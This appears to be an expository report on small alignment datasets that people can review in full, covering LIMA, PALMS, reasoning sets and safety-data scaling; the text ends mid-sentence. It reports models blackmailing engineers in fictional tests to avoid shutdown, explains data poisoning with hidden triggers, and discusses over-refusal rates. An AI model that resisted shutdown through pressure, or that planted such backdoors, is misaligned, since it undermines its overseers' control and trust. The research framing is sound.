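# Alignment Datasets Small Enough for Humans to Review Every Example

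## What a fully reviewed alignment dataset is and why anyone would want one

An alignment dataset is a collection of examples used after a language model's main training to teach it how to behave, rather than what to know. One example might pair a request for a celebrity's home address with a refusal, and another might pair a question about chest pain with advice to see a doctor. Large datasets now contain millions of examples, and nobody reads them all. A few contain only tens to a few thousand, so people can read every example.

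Full review means that at least one person reads every example in the dataset and decides whether to keep it. This covers only the last stage of a model's training. By then, the model has already learned from trillions of words and word fragments, and the review doesn't check any of that earlier text.

### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Developers gather an enormous body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict each token from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a fully open family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material in a stage called midtraining, and then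 on up to 100 billion tokens to accustom the models to long documents. A pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since both patterns occur on the web.

Post-training is all the training that follows. It took about nine of the 56 days spent training the larger Olmo 3 model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with the responses it should give. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now in a good assistant's reply.

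Preference training often comes next. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and the algorithm raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. A person doesn't have to do the marking. For one Olmo 3 preference set, Ettinger and colleagues used a response from a model with 32 billion parameters as the better one and a response from a model with 0.6 billion as the worse one.

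In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a way to score responses. The model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

An alignment dataset can be used at any of these stages, but reading every example works better at some than at others. In supervised fine-tuning, a reviewer can read everything the model will imitate before training starts. For each preference pair, a reviewer has to read two responses and check the verdict. In reinforcement learning, most of the material doesn't exist until the model generates it during training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss family of models whose reinforcement learning drew on 349,300 prompts; the smaller model's run generated roughly one million responses. A person could have read the prompts and scoring rules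 in advance, but not the responses. Small reviewed datasets are therefore mostly for supervised fine-tuning.

Alignment material can also be added before post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training at that stage on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, that portray AI systems making good choices. Reviewing every one of those documents would take far more work than reviewing the small datasets this report covers.

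### Reading everything and reading a sample

A dataset is fully reviewed if at least one person has read each example. The reader doesn't have to be an expert, and no second opinion is required. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, met a higher standard. Five graduate students checked all the records and their labels. Two of them read each record independently, and a third settled disagreements. Among other corrections, they changed 64 labels that named the source of a risk. *ATBench* is used to test models, not to train them, but the same procedure would work unchanged on training data.

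The usual substitute for full review is a sample audit, in which people read a random part of the dataset and use it to judge the rest. Sometimes nothing else is practical. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on a research agent, audited 200 tasks drawn at random from the agent's fine-tuning set, and a single task could take more than an hour to inspect.

Auditing a random sample is a good way to estimate what share of a dataset has a given problem. When an automatic check flagged 9,114 examples in one source dataset as possible copies of test questions, Xu and colleagues read 100 of them at random and estimated that about 71% of the flagged examples were actual copies. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is small enough for most decisions.

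Random samples often miss rare bad examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model audit fine-tuning sets of 1,000 rows by sampling 100 to 200 of them. If five of the 1,000 rows are bad, a random sample of 200 will miss any given bad row with probability 0.8, and all five with probability of about 0.8⁵, or one in three. If the 200 sampled rows are all clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the full set has fewer than 14 bad rows. Both calculations assume that whoever reads a bad row recognizes it. Full review relies on the same assumption, but it removes the risk that a bad row is missed because it wasn't sampled.

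### Small, human-written, human-reviewed

An alignment dataset can be small, written by people, or reviewed by people. None of these properties implies another, but descriptions of alignment data often conflate them.

The earliest well-known example combines them. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) announced that 80 question-and-answer texts of 40 to 340 words each could change the behavior of GPT-3, then its largest language model. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) describe writing the prompts themselves and hiring a professional writer for the answers. They gave the writer outlines for the ten prompts on topics where the model had done badly, and they checked and modified the answers to the other 70.

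*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known small dataset, is a less clear case. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, and people wrote nearly all of the text. But 600 of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, where the researchers judged the quality high enough to collect answers automatically. They filtered the Stack Exchange answers by user votes, length and first-person wording. They chose another 150 examples by hand from Reddit and wrote 200 answers themselves. The curation was careful, but it does not amount to a person reading and approving each of the 1,000 examples.

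*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used about 10,000 transcripts, a modest number by current standards, in an experiment on misconduct by AI agents. One model wrote the transcripts and another judged and filtered them. The *ATBench* records were also machine-made, but people reviewed all of them. Size limits human review only because reviewing more examples costs more, and a company with a hundred patient readers could review 100,000. wikiHow's more than 240,000 articles were written by people, but the collection is not small and no model developer has reviewed it in full.

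| Dataset | Date | Examples | Who wrote the responses | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values-targeted set, Solaiman and Dennison | June 2021 | 80 | A hired writer | The authors |
| LIMA, Zhou and colleagues | 2023 | 1,000 | Website users and the authors | Automatic filters for 600, manual selection or writing for most of the rest |
| Agent-conduct experiment, Kutasov and colleagues | May 2026 | About 10,000 | A language model | A language model |
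| Apertus 1.5 text fine-tuning mixture, Xu and colleagues | October 2026 | 3,707,851 | Models and people, across some 30 source datasets | Automatic filters, model judges, people for some flagged examples |

The last row counts only supervised fine-tuning on text; the same project also used 245,898 preference pairs. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centered model, describes a larger fine-tuning set of 22.2 million examples.

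These mixtures often contain tiny sets that a person could read in one sitting. The Apertus mixture contains 88 question-and-answer pairs about a charter of values. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 examples in Olmo 3's instruction set, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists one component of that set, labeled "Hardcoded", with 69. A developer who had read all 69 could truthfully claim to have reviewed that component in full, but it would be badly misleading to claim the same for the model's post-training. A reader of such claims should therefore always ask how many examples there are in total.

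### An invented case, and what lies beneath it

A hypothetical developer has an alignment dataset of 1,000 examples and about 750,000 tokens, the same size as LIMA. The average example is 750 tokens, somewhat more than a printed page. The developer plans to fine-tune an openly available pretrained model on this dataset alone, and wants to be able to tell customers that people have read every example.

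If that pretrained model had learned from 5.9 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 did, the reviewed text would come to about one part in eight million of the total. OpenAI's 80 examples stood in a similar relation to GPT-3: 120 kilobytes against 570 gigabytes, or one part in five million. (The announcement prints this as 0.000000211%, which is the fraction and not the percentage.)

A short final stage of training can change a model's behavior a great deal, which is why people use small datasets. But proportions like these limit what a reviewer can vouch for. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* discusses models that, in fictional test scenarios, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, but concluded that it came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to discourage it. If they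 are right, someone could have read every post-training example without finding the cause.

### Four claims for full review

The case for full review comes apart into four claims, and support for one is not support for the others.

One reason to review every example is that readers find errors. Xu and colleagues discovered that captions in an image dataset still contained fragments of the instructions given to the machine that wrote them. Aggregate checks had missed these fragments, and the trained model occasionally repeated the instructions. They also found that responses in a published safety dataset they had planned to use refused harmless requests and sometimes complied with dangerous ones. It is less certain that fixing errors improves the model much. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports that an automated cleanup of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection with 160,490 usable preference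 pairs, raised accuracy on the full benchmarks by at most about 0.6 points. An error should matter more in a small set, where it is one example in a thousand and the model may train on it several times, but this is an inference from arithmetic rather than a measured result.

Another claim is that full review helps catch sabotage. A poisoned example is a training example that someone has planted to give the model a behavior its developer does not want. The behavior may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the problem. In the invented case, a 200-example audit would have a one-in-three chance of missing all five poisoned examples. Under full review, someone would read all five, but might not notice anything wrong, because a competent saboteur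 writes examples that look ordinary.

Full review should also let the developer say what the training data contains, though not necessarily what the model learned from it. Zhou and colleagues can state that exactly 13 of their training prompts had some degree of toxicity or malevolence. With millions of examples, they would have had to rely on an automatic classifier for that count. Researchers at Anthropic showed with a toy experiment that models can learn different values from the same data. They first trained two models on different documents about the same cheese preferences. One model's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same chats about cheese, and each generalized to the value in its own earlier documents. A reviewer could have read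 every chat without knowing which value either model would learn from them.

The remaining claim is that an outsider can check the developer's work. For that, the dataset must be both small and published. Solaiman and Dennison had a dataset that anyone could read in an hour or two, but OpenAI's data policy kept them from sharing the 70 broad prompts or their answers. The Apertus project published its fine-tuning mixture, but its 3.7 million examples are too many for an outsider to read. The outsider also needs a provenance record of who or what wrote each example, when, and how it entered the dataset. Text sometimes reveals its origin. In one dataset that Xu and colleagues took over, some responses still contained the name of another model, EuroLLM. Usually the text gives no such sign, and a reader without a provenance record cannot verify who or what wrote it.

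### Three worries

The obvious objection to a small dataset is its limited coverage. Coverage is the share of situations met in use for which the dataset teaches the right conduct, either directly or because the model generalizes from the examples. A thousand examples cannot include every situation, so coverage depends almost entirely on generalization. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on habits from pretraining. Repeating a few examples more often does not fix this. When Xu and colleagues replayed a small portion of instruction data five times in a late stage of pretraining, benchmark scores rose but safety behavior got worse, which they attributed to overfitting on the handful of refusals in the data. Full review does not improve coverage by itself, because reviewers going through examples one at a time are judging only what is there.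 They also have to consider the dataset as a whole and ask what is missing.

A harder worry is that some effects of training data may be invisible to any reader. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even though the data show no sign of that trait. Where this happens, a reviewer could correctly approve all 1,000 examples in the invented case and still let through an unwanted trait, and reading more carefully would not help. The risk applies mainly to model-written datasets, which is one reason to keep authorship and review separate.

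Durability is how much of the aligned behavior remains after further training. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach a model good conduct, a different 1,000 might be enough to remove it. Someone might do this on purpose, which is called adversarial fine-tuning, or a customer might do it by accident while training the model to handle invoices. This is only a suspicion, since a habit could be easier to add than to erase. But anyone who can download the model in the invented case can try to remove the behavior, and the developer's review doesn't cover the data they will use.

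## How few examples can teach a model to behave as an assistant

The number of examples needed depends on what they have to teach. About a hundred can teach a pretrained model to answer in the right form, while teaching it to repair software can take tens of thousands. How many it takes to teach good conduct is much less certain, because most researchers who ask how few examples are enough have measured helpfulness or skill at mathematics.

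### Eighty answers for GPT-3

OpenAI's 2021 study is an exception because it measured the model's behavior. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics, such as health and relationships, and wrote a short position on each. The position on health was that the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. Most of the 80 training questions were about other things, including San Francisco's housing shortage, but every answer had to be consistent with the positions.

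They chose the dataset's size partly by trial. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on growing numbers of answers they had written themselves, then checked its punctuation, whether it answered the question, and whether its answers were about as long as the training answers. These measures mostly leveled off at around 60 examples, so they planned for 70 to leave some room. Because the measures covered only form and relevance, they can't show how many examples it takes to teach a value.

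They also revised the dataset once, after seeing where the model did badly on validation questions. The published results come from separate test questions. Still, the 80 examples reflect that revision, and a developer who trains once without checking the results may need more.

The main experiment used eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers compared the original model, a model fine-tuned on the 80 examples, and a control model fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Each model answered 40 test questions three times. Three people, who did not know which model had produced each answer, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position on its topic.

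The models trained on the 80 examples scored higher, and the improvement grew with model size and varied a lot by topic. The average rating rose from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. The training set contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the models had generalized to some extent. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that the models were drawing on pretraining text that already expressed the desired views.

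OpenAI described the control dataset as similar to the 80 examples in size and writing style, but its published samples are news items and encyclopedia passages that contain no questions. The control model may have done worse partly because it wasn't trained to answer questions. The researchers also looked at the words the models most often used for religious groups, and found that some of the smaller models still linked Muslims with terrorism after fine-tuning on the 80 examples.

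### LIMA's thousand

Two years later, Zhou and colleagues tried to train a general assistant on 1,000 examples. They started from LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and used no reinforcement learning or preference training. Judging by the average lengths they report, their hand-written examples supplied only about a tenth of the training text, though these have attracted most of the attention.

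| Source | Examples | Approximate share of text | How the examples were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | 34% | Automatically, by votes, length and wording |
| wikiHow | 200 | 48% | Automatically, spread across 19 categories |
| Reddit story prompts | 150 | 6% | By hand, from highly rated posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 2% | One at random from each of 50 tasks, some lightly edited |
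| The researchers | 200 | 10% | Written for the purpose |

The automatically selected examples supplied about 82% of the text. LIMA is good evidence that 1,000 examples can be enough, but it doesn't show what 1,000 human-reviewed examples would achieve.

Training ran for 15 passes over the data. As it continued, the model got worse at predicting held-out text, which normally means that a model is memorizing its examples, but its answers got better. The researchers therefore disregarded the held-out predictions and picked the final version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, using its answers to 50 development prompts.

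In the main test, each model answered 300 new prompts once, and crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA tied or won in 46% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. These were the versions available in April 2023, and current models are far stronger.

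LIMA also outperformed a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples. This comparison did the most to spread the idea that less is more. But a language model wrote Alpaca's responses, so the datasets differed in quality and authorship as well as size.

To separate the effects of quality, variety and quantity, Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality scored half a point higher on average than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something, though the researchers acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways too. Training on up to sixteen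 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no visible difference.

That last result shows only that a sixteenfold increase in answers from one website didn't make a model seem more helpful to ChatGPT. Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that adding new kinds of examples can help. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations of more than one turn, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 conversations and retrained the model, it failed on one of 46.

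The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model could learn from 1,000 examples, but training was more stable with at least 2,000.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that writing good examples for LIMA took a lot of mental effort and would be hard to scale up. They also acknowledged that the model was less robust than commercial products, since unlucky sampling or an adversarial prompt could produce a weak answer. On 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA responded safely 80% of the time, which would be a poor record for a public assistant.

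### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which of its many formats to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough, because the examples only have to draw out what the model can already do.

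The hypothesis appeals to anyone who wants to review every example, but it implies that the details of the model's behavior come from unreviewed pretraining text.

It is also vague about what counts as format and what counts as ability. The obvious test is whether a model trained on LIMA's examples does well only when judged on style. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran this test on two open MPT models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on a conventional set of 56,000 to 59,000 examples with many short questions and reading exercises.

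With GPT-4 as the judge, the larger LIMA-trained model's answers were preferred to those of the conventionally trained one 60.7% of the time. On 34 standard benchmarks, however, the LIMA-trained models scored lower. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, which GPT-4 may simply favor.

Jha and colleagues also trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the conventional set, and it did as well on the benchmarks as it did when trained on all 56,200. The smaller model needed 5,000 examples to match its full-set performance. LIMA did worse on the benchmarks because of the kind of examples it contained. Models trained on LIMA combined with these random subsets did well on both tests. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between the scores may be noise.

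People could review every example in a mixed set of 2,000 in a reasonable time, and using a set that small would give only slightly worse results on either measure.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found less reason for optimism in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each case. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor. Gains continue past 1,000 examples, but each one requires twice as many examples as the last. (The law must eventually fail, since no score can exceed 100%.) The pattern was less regular for instruction following, which is the closest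 of the four to alignment.

Sorting the models' mistakes by type showed that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This supports the hypothesis for style but counts against it for skill.

The paper's most useful experiment for a developer compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. On new problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the math version 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers side by side, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time. It favored a pleasant manner over a correct answer there, but on the multi-step questions it chose the version that was more often right.

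Something similar could happen with conduct. After 100 examples, a model might sound like a careful assistant, with the right warnings and a considerate tone, before it has learned when care is needed. None of these experiments tested that directly, but a developer who judges a small alignment dataset by how the answers sound could easily stop adding examples too soon.

### Measuring how much the examples add

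Part of the dispute is over what the hypothesis means. Raghavendra and colleagues took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, whereas Zhou and colleagues needed only good performance. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both readings with a quantity that researchers can estimate.

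They define a task T as a range of inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program P solves the task at level δ if its average score is at least δ. They then ask how short such a program can be when it has free use of a model with weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here len(P) is the program's length in bits, and P_θ is the program running with access to the model. If T is solving grade-school math problems and δ is 90%, then C(T_δ | θ) is the fewest bits of information anyone has to add to the model for it to get 90% of the problems right. The hypothesis is then that this number is small for many tasks that are hard without the model.

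No algorithm can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported the best they found. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained a small set of extra weights, and others contained training examples that the program used to fine-tune the model before answering. The researchers used the model itself to compress the examples, because text that the model predicts well takes up very few bits. They counted the data and the script toward a program's length, but not standard software libraries.

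The programs were very short. With a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of a photograph, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model solved 78.4% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for 72.2%. Without a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

If the model needed two bits to encode each token, an assumption made for illustration, the invented dataset's 750,000 tokens would come to about 190 kilobytes, a little more than the 151-kilobyte program. However, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model needed about 3.1 megabytes to reach its best result on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as writing only in lowercase. By this rough measure, 1,000 examples could improve the model a lot but still leave it short of its best result. Shorter programs may exist, so the true gap could be smaller.

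The researchers then compared pretrained models with post-trained versions. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach SmolLM3's best math score. For the post-trained versions of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, making the program longer than 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, hardly helped.

That short program comes after a great deal of other training. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens and Olmo 3's used 45 billion, about 60,000 times as much text as the invented dataset contains. The post-training data also included material for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could partly explain the effect. When a tiny dataset works on a model that has already been post-trained, much of the effect may come from a large dataset that nobody has read in full.

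This work barely addresses values. It deliberately describes models as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety. Estimating C(T_δ | θ) requires a scoring rule. Math problems have one that everyone accepts, but for good conduct someone would first have to write one.

### Small reasoning sets and the models beneath them

The best-known small datasets since LIMA teach models to reason at length before answering. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 hard questions, most of them mathematical, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 for difficulty and variety.

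They tested the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. After training on the chosen 1,000 examples, the model solved 15 problems. Training on all 59,000 raised this to 16, a difference well within the margin of error, but took 394 hours of processor time instead of seven. With 1,000 examples chosen at random, the model solved 11.

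Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a model on 817 examples they had filtered from a pool of tens of millions of problems. This raised its score on the same AIME problems from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same starting model on 100,000 examples from a general math collection lowered its score to 6.5%.

Both projects started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer, Alibaba, had already post-trained (hence "Instruct"). The results therefore don't show what 1,000 examples would do for a purely pretrained model, as in the invented case. Ye and colleagues also tried their 817 examples on an older Qwen chat model of the same size, and it scored only 10.0%. They attribute the difference to better pretraining data in the newer model. That is plausible, but the two models also had different post-training, which could explain some or all of the difference.

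Any claim about how few examples are enough should specify the starting model. Even a model labeled "pretrained" may already have been trained on examples of assistant behavior. The Apertus developers, for example, mixed instruction data into a late stage of pretraining.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 dataset correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose, because they wanted to teach a way of working through problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook that still teaches "The LIMA Principle", lists factual accuracy in every response as a requirement for a small dataset. The s1 dataset suggests that this is too strict for reasoning. Wrong answers probably do more harm in alignment data, where the answer is usually what the model is meant to learn. A response that helps with a request the model should refuse contains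 no useful method to learn.

### When more examples keep helping

Reasoning may be unusually well suited to small datasets. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its quantity, and that adding data sometimes hurts. But a DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 72.6% on the AIME problems, while the best version of s1 scored 56.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could close that gap.

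Other tasks need many more examples. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports training an AI agent to fix software problems, a job that takes around a hundred steps. The agent's success rate rose from 6.2% with no examples to 57.8% with 60,000, and the gains began to flatten only after 48,000.

*PhysFieldBench* (2026), which tests whether models that handle images understand physical fields, shows a different pattern. The model learned almost nothing from 900 examples but most of what it would learn from 2,250. A developer who tried 450 examples and then 900 might reasonably have concluded that more data would not help.

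| Study | What the examples taught | Result with fewer | Result with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Helpful answers | Similar grade | No gain from up to 16 times as many |
| Jha and colleagues, larger model | Standard benchmarks | 1,000: on a par with the full set | 56,200: no clear gain |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Competition math | 1,000 selected: 15 of 30 problems | 59,000: 16 of 30 problems |
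| *PhysFieldBench* | Understanding physical fields | 900: score of 4.06 | 2,250: 45.90; 4,500: 47.65 |
| *SWE-Master* | Repairing software | None: 6.2% | 60,000: 57.8% |

The number of examples needed seems to depend on what the model can already do. A set of 1,000 is often enough to get a model to use an ability it already has, but usually too small to teach it a new one. Behaving as an assistant probably involves both. Pretraining text contains many polite refusals, so a model should learn their form quickly. It may need more examples to learn which requests to refuse, especially in situations that pretraining text rarely describes.

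More examples can also make a model worse at kinds of task that are not in the training set. In *PhysFieldBench*, going from 2,250 to 4,500 examples raised the score on the kinds of task in the training set from 52.59 to 58.15, but lowered it on other kinds from 25.83 to 16.17. A developer who adds examples to an alignment dataset should therefore test the model on situations that the dataset leaves out.

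The large open datasets described earlier contain millions of examples each, which shows that developers still expect more data to help. Their size alone doesn't prove that the last million examples helped. Those datasets also have to teach coding, mathematics and many languages, which an alignment dataset doesn't have to do.

### Training on the same examples again

A developer who can't review more examples can still train on the reviewed ones more often. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments that held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often examples were repeated. With 10,000 training steps, a model might train on 10,000 examples once or 1,000 examples ten times. On difficult math and science questions, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters did better with fewer examples and more repetition.

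*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, adding fresh examples and stopping after about two passes. It focuses mainly on the abilities a model loses in fine-tuning. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 on IFEval before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two passes over a set of support tasks, and 0.34 after eight. By then it had specialized in the support tasks and stopped following other instructions.

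These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first study measured only the skill that the examples taught, while the second also measured other skills. A model that already follows instructions well can lose much of that skill when it is trained repeatedly on the same examples. The developer in the invented case starts from a pretrained model, which has less of this skill to lose. LIMA started from a similar model, and its best versions came after five to ten passes through its examples.

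Training on the same examples repeatedly gives the reviewers nothing more to read, but it also repeats any errors they missed. There is no reliable rule for when to stop, since Zhou and colleagues found that the usual automatic measure got worse as the model's answers got better. The developer would do better to save the model after every pass through the data and have people compare its answers on prompts outside the training set.

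## Choosing examples so that a small set covers enough situations

Zhou and colleagues included only 13 safety examples in LIMA's training set, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten malicious prompts, compared with 18 of the other 20. With so few malicious prompts, the true rate of safe responses to them could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the individual failures are more informative than the percentage. LIMA refused a plainly harmful request for a celebrity's address, but it failed more often when the harm was implicit. For example, one user, tired of a neighbor's barking dog, planned to slip something into its food and asked what would look natural. LIMA suggested a sedating antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines.

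This is a failure of coverage. LIMA's training set contained many practical how-to answers, and the question about the dog resembles a request for household advice. Thirteen examples were apparently too few to train the model to distinguish the two. The model did better with unfamiliar formats. Zhou and colleagues graded its answers to 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine, and 16 met the prompt's requirements.

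### How quickly safety gains level off

The obvious remedy is to add safety examples, and the first few hundred help a lot. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on Alpaca's 52,000 general instructions, so that it could answer questions but had no safety training. They then trained copies of it on 600 to 1,800 safety examples and tested each copy on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless prompts written to look harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

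| Safety examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Going from 600 to 1,000 examples cut unsafe responses from 55 to 20. The next 800 examples removed only six more. Over-refusal barely changed.

The harmful test prompts behind these encouraging figures came from the same collection as the training examples, so the table shows how fast a model learns to handle similar prompts. Li and colleagues also ran a broader comparison with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each training step) and tests from other sources. In that comparison, a model trained on 2,400 random examples from the same collection gave unsafe responses to 8.1% of one benchmark's jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful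 request to get past a model's training. Training on all 19,000 examples lowered this only to 7.3%. The gains leveled off here too, but at a much higher failure rate than in the table.

The leveling off also seems to depend on where the model starts. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on 800 safe answers written by GPT-4, covering four areas such as cybercrime. The model then answered only 12% to 20% of test prompts safely, about as many as before fine-tuning. With 8,000 answers, it responded safely to 71% to 79%. The 800-example model also scored below 2 out of 10 for informativeness, and the paper describes its answers as irrelevant, so it may barely have learned to answer questions. The developer in the invented case also starts from a pretrained model, so the 1,000 examples have to teach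 it both to answer and to behave.

A model that can already answer questions needs very few examples to learn to refuse. Xie, Huang and colleagues found in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals in a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. But a low rate of unsafe answers doesn't show whether the model has learned which requests it should refuse.

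### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe by most measures, and training only on safety examples can make a model refuse too much. In Li and colleagues' broader comparison, a model trained on 2,400 safety examples alone gave unsafe responses to an average of 2% of harmful prompts, but it also refused 56% of harmless ones. (The over-refusal rates in the table are much lower, partly because the tests and the learning rate were different.) When half of the 2,400 examples were harmless requests that look harmful, each with a helpful answer, over-refusal fell to 28% and the unsafe rate rose to 4%. Training on the harmless requests alone gave 18% over-refusal and a 27% unsafe rate.

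The trade-off was better in the smaller experiment. Adding 1,200 examples of harmless prompts that look harmful to 1,200 safety examples cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, while the unsafe rate rose from 0.85% to 1.10%. The model wrongly refused 53 fewer of the 500 harmless prompts and gave five more unsafe responses to the 2,000 harmful ones.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has already learned from pretraining what harmful content looks like, and needs to learn where the boundary lies. If so, the most useful examples are close to the boundary, on either side. For instance, one invented prompt might ask how to sedate a neighbor's dog secretly, and another how to calm one's own dog during fireworks. Training on only the first kind of example could produce a model that refuses to discuss sedatives for dogs.

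It is unclear how much adding safety examples increases over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that as the number of safety examples grew, safety gains dwindled and over-refusal rose noticeably. It recommends a small subset balanced across types of behavior and harm. Li and colleagues saw no clear rise in over-refusal between 600 and 1,800 examples.

The wording of the responses also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on responses that contained only a refusal, only the reasons for it, or both. With 256 to 2,048 safety examples, the models trained on reasons alone wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests. This is probably because models can easily learn and overuse a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", while a reason has to fit the request.

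### Selecting a thousand examples from a large pool

Few developers write all their examples from scratch. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) built a safety dataset for reasoning models by starting with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 public sources. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961. The researchers wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, then gave DeepSeek-R1 each instruction with the relevant policy and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the right policy rules, and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three.

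To get from there to 1,000 without losing variety, the researchers repeatedly discarded the example with the highest value of

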